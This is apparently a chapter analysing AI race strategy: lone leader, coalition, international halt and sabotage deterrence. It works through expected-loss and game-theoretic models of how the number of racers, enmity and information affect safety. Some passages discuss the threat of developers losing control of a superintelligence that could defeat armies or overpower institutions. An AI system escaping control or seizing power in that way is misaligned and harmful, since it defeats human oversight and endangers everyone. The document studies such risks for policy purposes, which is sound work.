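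Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic prompts its competitors to try to reach superintelligence before it does, as well as to copy some of its safety practices. He might accept that tradeoff if the practices were good enough, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can set an example from second place. He also doubts one of the signals Amodei relies on, because applicants to Anthropic have reason to praise whatever it is known for, which may give competitors a false impression of what recruits care about.

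Amodei's essay, which Mowshowitz was criticising, already contains part of an answer. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works for a developer that is behind, though less powerfully. He also argues that stopping is infeasible because others will go ahead regardless, and that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers build. Mowshowitz had complained about the first argument in an earlier post, *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He replies to the second that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely.

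Anthropic could give up the lead and keep most of its influence if second place works almost as well, but if being first matters a lot, the extra influence might justify some acceleration. Neither writer measures how much faster good practices spread from the leading company, or how much sooner dangerous systems arrive because a careful company is in the lead.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told the companies to stop asking others to slow down with them. If their unreleased models frighten them, he wrote, they should slow down without waiting for anyone's permission. He pointed out that slowing down is also in their own interest, since they could face enormous liability claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. His advice suits a company with a long lead, but one only a month ahead would soon be overtaken by a less cautious competitor.

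### Three claims about a lone leader

People who favour a lone leader often run together three claims: that it is faster, that it is safer, and that everyone else is better off if it wins. The expected-loss calculation separates them. Let q be the probability that the rival wins, r the trusted developer's risk of causing a disaster if it wins, r′ the rival's risk, and h the harm from a safe win by the trusted developer. Then

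expected loss = (1 − q)r + qr′ + q(1 − r′)v + (1 − q)(1 − r)h.

A faster developer has a lower q, a safer one has a lower r, and one that uses its victory well has a lower h. A project could easily do well on one of these and badly on another.

A lone leader is faster only if quick decisions are worth more than the people, machines and supplies that partners would bring. The United States cannot currently make advanced chips by itself. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that parts from the existing supply chain could carry Chinese devices for surveillance or sabotage into a national project's data centres, and that moving production home would take years. A self-sufficient project would therefore start late. To stay ahead, the lone leader would also need security good enough to keep the rival from copying its progress, and would have to avoid provoking the rival into moving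 faster.

A lone leader is safer only if it recognises danger in time and uses its lead to reduce it. The case for such a leader is much stronger than the case for one that sprints. Suppose it holds the rival to a 10% chance of winning and uses its lead to halve its own disaster risk, from 30% to 15%. If the leader's safe win does no harm, its expected loss is 0.165 + 0.07v. The coalition's is 0.23 + 0.21v, which is higher at every value of v. But putting development under one command does not by itself produce this caution. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes that the American government takes direct control of AGI development, and still identifies seven safety features to reduce the risks.

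Others are better off only if the winner shares the benefits, refrains from dominating other countries, and keeps control of what it has built. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Losing the race is less terrible if the advantage is modest, which weakens the reason to rush, but an overwhelming advantage would make the winner more dangerous to everyone else.

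Aschenbrenner trusts American institutions to restrain the winner, and mentions generals who would refuse illegal orders. But he warns that a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with perfectly obedient machines. The same machines would make the generals' refusal a weaker safeguard in a democracy.

Even a fairly small harm from monopoly can reverse the comparison. At v = 0.5, the lone leader with a 15% disaster risk has an expected loss of 0.20 + 0.765h, while the coalition's is 0.335 if its safe win does no harm. The coalition is better whenever h, the harm from monopoly, is above about 0.18. Someone who thinks that one country's monopoly on superintelligence would be a fifth as bad as a disaster, and that shared control would be harmless, should prefer the coalition even to a lone leader that is both faster and safer.

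## The case for bringing the rival in, or for stopping everyone

Advocates of a coalition and of a lone leader both want someone they trust to stay ahead of the rival. Other writers think such a race endangers everyone, including the winner. Some of them would agree on limits with the rival or halt development everywhere. Others would rely on each side's ability to stop the other from seizing control.

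### Why winning may not help

In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) attacks the "entente" that Amodei proposed the same year. He argues that a Western race virtually guarantees a Chinese one, and that both sides will then neglect safety. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls the race to AGI a suicide race because both sides lose massively if either one finishes.

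This conclusion depends on his forecast that people will learn to build AGI before they learn to control it. His research group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, and he thinks a solution is very unlikely to arrive in time if companies keep expanding their systems quickly. He complains that most work on "alignment" trains a model not to say harmful things, which may leave its goals unchanged. He challenges companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. A company with a working plan would have no good reason to hide it, because it would want the winner to use the plan if it lost the race itself.

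The result of the expected-loss formula depends heavily on this forecast. Suppose any developer who wins has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. The lone sprinter leaves the rival a 10% chance of winning, which gives an expected loss of 0.90 + 0.01v. The coalition leaves the rival a 30% chance, which gives 0.90 + 0.03v. Even if a hostile leader is as bad as a disaster, the two losses differ by only 0.02, and waiting for better methods of control could reduce the loss far more. At the disaster risks of 15% to 30% used earlier, who wins still matters a great deal. Tegmark notes that Amodei and Aschenbrenner also take loss of control seriously, but predict that they will avoid it.

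Tegmark would develop "tool AI" at full speed, by which he means controllable systems that help people achieve specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for AI as it does for drugs and aircraft. Jet engines must have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour of operation, and he would let nobody build potentially uncontrollable AGI without a similar numerical guarantee.

Tegmark expects governments to adopt such rules without waiting for a treaty, because neither Washington nor Beijing gains by letting its own companies build something that could overthrow it. The two could then align their standards and press other countries to follow. But a government that believes its companies can control AGI has no such reason to stop them, so this plan also depends on officials accepting his forecast.

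Without relying on that forecast, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that two beliefs that motivate a race to superintelligence also make racing extremely dangerous. They accept both beliefs: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand what is at stake and care most about their own survival. For the advantage to be decisive, the technology would have to improve too quickly for others to keep up and defeat nuclear deterrents, because otherwise the losing state could still retaliate.

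A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with a limited strike that it hopes will not start a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the racing state to avoid this danger. The rival might not understand the technology's importance, but then there is no race. The racing state might hide its progress, which is difficult for a project that needs so much energy, equipment and staff. Or the rival might expect to win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. The racing state also has to prevent theft of its research to keep its lead, but doing so gives the rival more reason to attack.

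The builder might also lose control of the technology. The sudden improvement that would make the advantage decisive would leave researchers very little time to adapt their safety methods. If they failed, they would lose control of a system that could defeat the world's armies. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

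### Whether the argument reaches a slow coalition

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should prefer slow, cooperative development, and a coalition of trusted developers could claim to offer it. Moving slowly gives the coalition more time for safety research. Sharing control, as Forethought proposes, also makes it harder for one country's leaders to seize the technology.

The danger of war is harder to avoid. Katzke and Futerman argue that any leader that pulls away gradually gives its rival more time to see what is coming and interfere, and this applies to a slow coalition. They also warn that China and Russia have reason to fear a coalition that seeks "robust military superiority", in Amodei's phrase. But they expect slower progress to spread across borders, so a slow leader might never gain a decisive advantage, in which case its rival would have less reason to attack. They accept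 that the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

In the worked example at v = 0.8, the sprinter's expected loss was 0.356 and the coalition's was 0.398. Suppose the sprint has a 7% chance of provoking a war as bad as a disaster, and the coalition has none. The sprinter's loss rises to 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.356 = 0.401, and the coalition becomes the better plan. If both have the same chance of provoking a war, the sprinter still has the lower expected loss. The argument therefore favors the coalition over the sprinter only if the coalition frightens its rival less.

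How far the criticism applies to a coalition depends on what the coalition wants as well as how fast it moves. A group that keeps a modest lead, shares its safety research and gives the rival believable assurances avoids much of the criticism, but Amodei's 2024 entente does not. His 2026 plan is slower but still denies China chips. Forethought's project would open a large lead over everyone outside it, although China could join.

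### A halt in each state's own interest

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence creates a trust dilemma rather than the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, which is the usual objection to a halt. In a trust dilemma, each state most wants both to hold back, and it races only if it expects the other to race.

They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their table gives the 2 to the state that holds back. That makes holding back the better choice even when the other state races, which contradicts their text. If the racer gets the 2 instead, a state does better by holding back whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will hold back too. Verification could then be enough even if it were far from perfect.

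The result depends on how much a state gains by racing while the other holds back. If that is worth 9 instead of 2, the required probability rises from one-ninth to one-half. If it is worth more than 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, and a state does better by racing even when it is certain the other will hold back.

Katzke and Futerman's own example shows how easily restraint can fail. In it, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese success as bad as losing control, it will build. That decision would change only if an agreement cut the chance of China building to below 10%, or if American officials also counted the risks of war and tyranny against building.

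*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when a pause would serve each state's interest. In its game, two states each choose to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely and −C if there is a disaster. W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. C can be greater than 1, so a disaster can be much worse than losing. A racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, a figure based on surveys of experts. A state that pauses and still wins causes none.

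If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ = 0.1.

Two equally capable states with σ = 0.1 and W = 1 each have an expected payoff of 0.5 if both pause. If only one races, it wins 82% of the time and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). A state whose rival pauses therefore prefers to pause too once C exceeds about 1.6. If its rival races, it prefers to pause only once C exceeds about 8.9. Between those values, each state will do whatever it expects the other to do.

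The table applies their formulas to three sizes of lead, with the same σ and W.

| Lead (Δ) | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | C above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | C above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |

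A large lead can make the leader willing to pause while the laggard still sees a chance to overtake it. A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If the prize, W, falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for equally capable states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also makes a pause easier, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race. If the uncertainty, σ, doubles to 0.2 while W stays at 1, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

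In the worked example, these values of C convert to values of v through v = W/(1 + C). Two equally capable states can sustain a pause if a hostile leader is less than about 39% as bad as a disaster. They will pause without needing to trust each other if a hostile leader is less than about 10% as bad. Officials who put v near 1, as Trump and Bessent seem to, will race in every row of the table.

Roussel and colleagues call the cautious option in their game a moratorium, but one state still wins when both choose it. The game therefore describes two very careful developers better than it describes a halt, which would also postpone the technology's benefits. Each state chooses only once, and the model leaves out inspection.

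The seven researchers argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing experts' warnings, polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the safety institutes that governments have since founded. But they accept that competition still dominates. Trump's remarks in September 2026 suggest that public alarm has not persuaded him. Two of the seven have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

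### Former rivals against a common enemy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about superintelligence, wants an international agreement to halt the advance of AI capabilities until people can build superintelligence safely. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) likens the agreement to a wartime alliance, probably led by the United States and China, in which the technology itself is the enemy. (It includes the rival, so it is not a coalition in the sense used here.)

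MIRI points out that enemies have often joined forces against a greater threat. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, welcomed the Soviet Union as an ally as soon as Germany invaded it. Governments will also pay heavily to survive. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of annual GDP, and MIRI expects a halt to development to cost far less.

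The agreement would go further than treaties that keep dangerous weapons away from terrorists, because it would prohibit everyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. It would also stop the research that leads to superintelligence, so anyone who cheated would have to do years of research in secret before starting the final training run. MIRI intends the halt to be temporary but thinks it might have to last for decades.

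In the plausible scenario MIRI describes, one superpower is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has serious doubts about going ahead. MIRI concedes that people could object that the threat is not clear, external or possible to defeat. In most of its historical examples, the enemy was already attacking or conquering territory. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and each ally might be tempted to build it in the hope of controlling it, whereas the Allies had no comparable temptation to create another Nazi army.

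### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think fear of sabotage might prevent a race, though they do not expect trust to. A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence endangers its rivals, who would be at its mercy if it succeeded and would suffer the disaster too if it lost control of the technology. They therefore have a reason to stop the project, by means ranging from covert interference to open attack, and a state that expects this has little to gain by starting.

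Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers in the Cold War. They believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Each country could still compete by using AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces, and deterrence would apply only to attempts to dominate everyone else. They reject an American Manhattan Project for AI because rivals could see it from space and attack it before it succeeded.

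They want governments to maintain this standoff deliberately. Each side should state in advance how it would respond to a dangerous project, so that the other does not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. Governments should put large data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary AI services. They also want governments to agree not to build data centres that nobody could disable, much as a 1972 treaty limited missile defences.

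The main objection is that the threat may not be believable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that appears harmless. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop a project. But Rendall and colleagues add that leaders might take the risk anyway, as Kennedy did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if they could see a rival's AI improving itself very quickly.

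Whether a government attacks a rival's project depends partly on how dangerous it thinks the project is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has a 10% chance of causing a war as bad as the ruin the government fears from the project, and otherwise stops the project half the time. If the government thinks the project has a 40% chance of ruining it, waiting has an expected loss of 0.40 and attacking has an expected loss of 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.28, so it attacks. If it thinks the chance of ruin is only 5%, the expected loss is 0.05 from waiting and about 0.12 from attacking, so it waits. Deterrence therefore works only if the racing state expects its rival to be alarmed early enough to act.

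The objection also weakens part of Katzke and Futerman's case. They treat a rival's attack as a reason not to race, while Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of one will prevent the race. If no government would attack, the race is less likely to cause a war, but the threat won't restrain anyone. MIRI also doubts deterrence, because it thinks some powerful actors want the rewards of superintelligence too much for threats to stop them. It concludes that other countries must make it impossible for those actors to build superintelligence.

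### Whether anyone could check

Advocates of a coalition can reply, as Aschenbrenner does, that a promise to stop is worth little if nobody can verify it. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that a halt without verification would be "toothless", because each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would continue its own work.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because a superintelligence project would currently need enormous data centres that satellites could see. But a satellite image does not show whether the machines inside are training a new model or serving customers. An inspector who could tell might also learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this conflict between openness and security is the main reason arms control is so rare.

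They think the conflict is milder for superintelligence than for AI in general, because countries could keep the largest training runs away from their military systems. They would also use whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors that would report only whether a site was complying, though they call the idea speculative. All of this becomes harder if developers learn to spread training across many sites or use fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

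A coalition can check its own members more easily, but it has the same problem checking the rival. If it can't tell whether China has stopped, it may also struggle to tell how close China is, and so how much of its lead it can safely give up.

### The incident hotline

The United States and China have begun to cooperate on a much smaller scale. In May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 25 September, the White House announced that the two countries would also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement the next day (VietNamNet, *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*).

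In November, Bessent said the US-China channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). An earlier proposal, described in Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, covered AI systems acting out of control anywhere in the world and actions by autonomous systems that the other side might mistake for an attack.

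Such a warning could prevent an accident from starting a conflict, but the channel does not limit how fast either country develops AI. Trump said after the summit that the United States would not share its advances because it was so far ahead. Tom's Hardware described China as less keen on joint pacing and suspicious that others could use it to hold back Chinese AI.

The channel's practical details are also unsettled. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones require a warning. As of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Chris McGuire,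 a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. He said China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up.

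## How the number of racers and their enmity change the danger

The case for a coalition depends on the assumption that developers can be more careful once they stop competing with one another. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models relevant to this assumption. In the models considered here, each racer decides only once how much safety to give up for speed.

In the simplest model, by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score (capability minus safety) wins, and the winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity.

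### Why a small lead makes the leader reckless

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore undercuts the leader when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as e.

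For example, a leader with capability 1.0 facing a laggard with capability 0.9, at enmity e = 0.5, chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also derives the laggard's safety level, which is (1 − e)Δ/e, where Δ is the capability gap, or 0.1 here. Both teams then score 0.8. The more capable team wins ties in the model, but the leader would lose if it took any more precaution.

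In this version of the model, the laggard never wins, but the danger of the race depends on the laggard's enmity and not on how much the leader fears losing. An offer that makes losing less painful for the laggard therefore lets the leader be more careful.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, calculate the effect of one such offer, in which all the competing firms promise that the winner will donate a share of its enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the lead is 0.1 and enmity e is 1, so the leader's safety is 0.1. If the firms pledge half the prize and consider the donation 40% as bad as a disaster, the formula reduces effective enmity to 0.625 and raises safety to 0.16. A pledge of 90% raises safety to 0.64. When the lead is this small, only a very large pledge makes much difference, and the winner might be powerful enough to break it.

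### Merging two of three teams

Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers but do not model one. In an example that extends their formula with invented numbers, three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, enmity is 1, and each team knows the others' capabilities. The leader is 0.1 ahead of its nearest competitor, so its safety level is 0.1 and the chance of a disaster is 90%.

If the first two teams merge and the new team is as capable as the better of the two, its nearest competitor is 0.5 behind, so safety rises to 0.5. But if the merged project leaks enough to lift the third team from 0.5 to 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.2 and safety falls back to 0.2.

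The table adds cases in which the merged team is slower or faster than its better half was.

| Situation | Leader's capability | Nearest competitor's capability | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate teams | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Merger, no leaks | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Merger that leaks | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Merger that slows work, no leaks | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% |
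| Merger that slows work a little and leaks | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Merger that speeds up work, no leaks | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 30% |

The merger makes the race safer as long as the capability it loses and the capability it leaks add up to less than 0.4, the gap between the second and third teams before the merger. A merger therefore helps most when two friendly teams are close together and the outsider is far behind both.

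If the outsider is in second place, a merger between the first and third teams removes no pressure, so it helps only if the extra people and machines make the leader more capable. A merger between two leading American AI companies with a Chinese competitor well behind them fits the favourable case, but a merger between an American company and a distant ally to hold off a close Chinese competitor does not.

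### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger before anyone knows the teams' capabilities, each of which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. When μ is large, differences in skill matter more than differences in caution, so a team gains less by taking risks. The average danger also depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, every team chooses the same safety level s. If one of the n teams reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth es, where e is the enmity between teams, so the team gains εes/μ. It also loses ε/n, because it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and would then be less safe. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level, or complete safety (s = 1) if μ/(en) is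 above 1. Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the safety each one chooses, unless μ/(en) was above 1 before the doubling.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams and e is their enmity. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they can win only if the others are weaker still. If all capabilities are public, the leader again chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. Extra teams make a narrow lead more likely, since the average gap between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1).

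The table applies their formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In one example where capabilities are public, reducing the number of bitter competitors from five to two lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. Keeping all five but halving their enmity lowers it almost as much, to 45%.

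Adding teams can make this race less dangerous if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field makes it less likely that a weak and reckless team will win. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. But Armstrong and colleagues think splitting a team would help only in unusual circumstances, and its former members would have to forget what they knew about each other.

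Knowledge of capabilities also tends to increase the danger. In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know no one's capability, including their own, than when they know some or all of them, and it is often much lower. But when μ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each knows both.

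### Spending on speed or safety

Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as fixed, so their teams choose only how cautious to be. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms together spend more of them on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. This supports consolidation more directly than a result about the number of teams alone, because merging firms would keep their combined resources.

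The three economists also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

A hypothetical example shows why joining a dangerous race can be rational. Suppose four firms are racing, there is a 20% chance of disaster, and everyone would lose 10 if it happened. A fifth firm that stays out has an expected loss of 2. If it joins without changing the risk, it has a one-in-five chance of winning a prize worth 1.5, provided there is no disaster. Its expected loss falls to 1.76. It would still join if its entry raised the risk of disaster to 22%. All five firms would be better off if nobody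 raced, but none can stop the race by withdrawing alone.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of disaster also depends on the critical size. They reduce the risk when the number of firms is below that size, because firms then spend more on safety as well as speed, and increase it when the race is more crowded. Dziuda therefore recommends combining fewer competitors with more support for those that remain. A merger does some of both, since it removes one competitor and gives the merged firm the resources of its parts.

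This result complicates joint denial, because a government that restricts chips for every firm may reduce the danger in a crowded race but increase it in a small one. Export controls against one rival reduce only that rival's resources, but they too could leave it with less to spend on safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. Such a project would have to put safety before speed. The national programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed was designed mainly for speed, so it would need major changes to qualify.

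Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that labs race harder when there are more of them, but in a model where each lab keeps its own computing power when others enter. Each lab chooses what share of that power to spend on making AI more capable. When there are more labs, each accounts for a smaller part of the total danger, so it takes less of the harm into account when it speeds up. Each lab also has more competitors from whom it can take the prize.

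Gan's illustration starts with three labs that each spend half their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. With two labs, that share falls to 11% and the chance of catastrophe to 53%. With four or five, the share rises to 95%, the maximum the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe to 81%. The 75% is an assumption, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their size. The figures also fit a lab leaving the race better than a merger, because the departing lab takes its computing power with it.

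Joint control can sometimes lead to an earlier release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares two competing firms with two that maximise their joint profit. Each firm can release an AI system immediately or test it privately first. Competing firms may hurry if the first to release gains an advantage. But if private tests are unreliable and the systems are similar, each may wait to see whether the other's product turns out to be safe, and the firms would then release their systems sooner if they acted together. This result depends on being able to withdraw a product that proves unsafe, which would not help with an AI that had already escaped control.

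### A model in which two racers are the worst number

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about the number of racers. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In Polborn's model, which predates the joint paper, every racer deploys its technology and the least restricted version determines the danger. Nobody in this model knows in advance how far a developer can loosen the restrictions before causing a catastrophe.

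A racer that is more careful than the riskiest one lowers its own chance of winning and makes no one safer, so all the racers choose the same level of restriction. Whether they can sustain a given level depends only on the racer that values winning most, because it has the strongest reason to loosen its restrictions.

When there are many racers, a racer that loosens its restrictions slightly is less likely to win as a result, but a catastrophe would be just as bad for it. Competition is therefore most dangerous with two racers, provided that no racer values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. A single developer would have no competitive reason to take the risk.

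In one of Polborn's numerical examples, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and small differences in strength matter greatly. His formula puts the chance of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome at 42% with two racers, 39% with three, 32% with five and 21% with ten. It is also always stable for every racer to be as reckless as possible, because no racer can reduce the danger by being careful alone.

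If two of three racers merge into a coalition, the danger rises slightly, from 39% to 42%. If the excluded rival is the most willing to gamble, the coalition matches its recklessness, however cautious its members would like to be. Merging helps only if it leaves a single developer, which can't happen while the rival is still racing.

Polborn's assumption that every racer deploys its product fits today's AI industry well, since many companies release models. The assumption of a common danger threshold is less convincing, because it implies that five systems with the same restrictions are no more dangerous than one, although five projects could make five different mistakes. When Gan gives each lab its own fixed contribution to the danger, labs sometimes devote less computing power to capability research as others enter, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to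 five.

Experiments with AI players have not resolved the disagreement. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) found no uniform effect of group size when language models played a simplified, repeated race with three to five players.

### Decisive races and what rivals know

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, but a slightly weaker research team can be lucky. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore give a state with performance k₁ a probability of

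e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

of beating one with performance k₂. (The e here is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity.) Performance is capability minus safety, as before, and m measures how decisive the race is. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time if m = 1, 65% if m = 6 and more than 99% if m = 50.

Races are usually more dangerous when the slightest advantage decides the winner, because both sides then have a strong reason to cut corners on safety. If luck matters a great deal, a state gains little by cutting safety, so neither side is willing to take much risk. Talk of an imminent breakthrough can therefore increase the danger by persuading governments that a small advantage will be decisive.

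Public knowledge of capabilities can calm a race or make it worse. States compete harder when they learn they are close, and less when they learn they are far apart, because the laggard then has little chance of catching up. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m, the decisiveness of the race, reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

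This matters for Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. If the evaluators revealed that two companies were almost level in a highly decisive race, both might compete harder. The models concern knowledge of capability and do not show that sharing evidence about safety practices is dangerous, so evaluators could reduce the problem by keeping details of a company's progress confidential.

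Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War missile race to illustrate the effects of secrecy. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were producing missiles like sausages, hoping to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rapidly built its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles, and it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Reliable evidence of the real gap might have prevented much of the build-up.

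The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had the effect the model predicts for close competitors. It showed the United States that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower gave the delayed American satellite programme a higher priority. The Americans launched a satellite four months after Sputnik. These cases illustrate the mechanisms but are weak tests of the model, because they mainly show governments speeding up and don't show how much safety those governments gave up.

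The danger increases further if the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. Each state's precautions then control a smaller part of the total risk, so each state has less reason to take them. A merger could help by stopping one set of experiments, but it would not stop those of a rival outside the coalition.

### When friends and enemies differ

Armstrong and colleagues assume the same level of enmity between every pair of teams. In a coalition, however, the members are supposed to trust one another much more than they trust the outsider. This difference can reverse the result of the merger example.

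The teams are again at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and the outsider in third place still has an enmity of 1. If the second team has an enmity of only 0.2 towards the leader, it will not undercut the leader until safety exceeds 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. The outsider imposes the same limit, since it is 0.5 behind. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of 0.5 without a merger. A perfect merger adds no safety, and the leaky merger reduces it from 0.5 to 0.2.

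If enmity between the two friendly teams is 0.5, staying separate gives a safety level of 0.2, the same as the leaky merger. The merger is safer only when their enmity is higher than that. Developers may therefore gain most from merging when they trust each other least, which is also when they may find it hardest to agree.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, based on evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. If they are right about this difference, a coalition of democracies would still feel pressure from a careless outsider even with no rivalry among its members.

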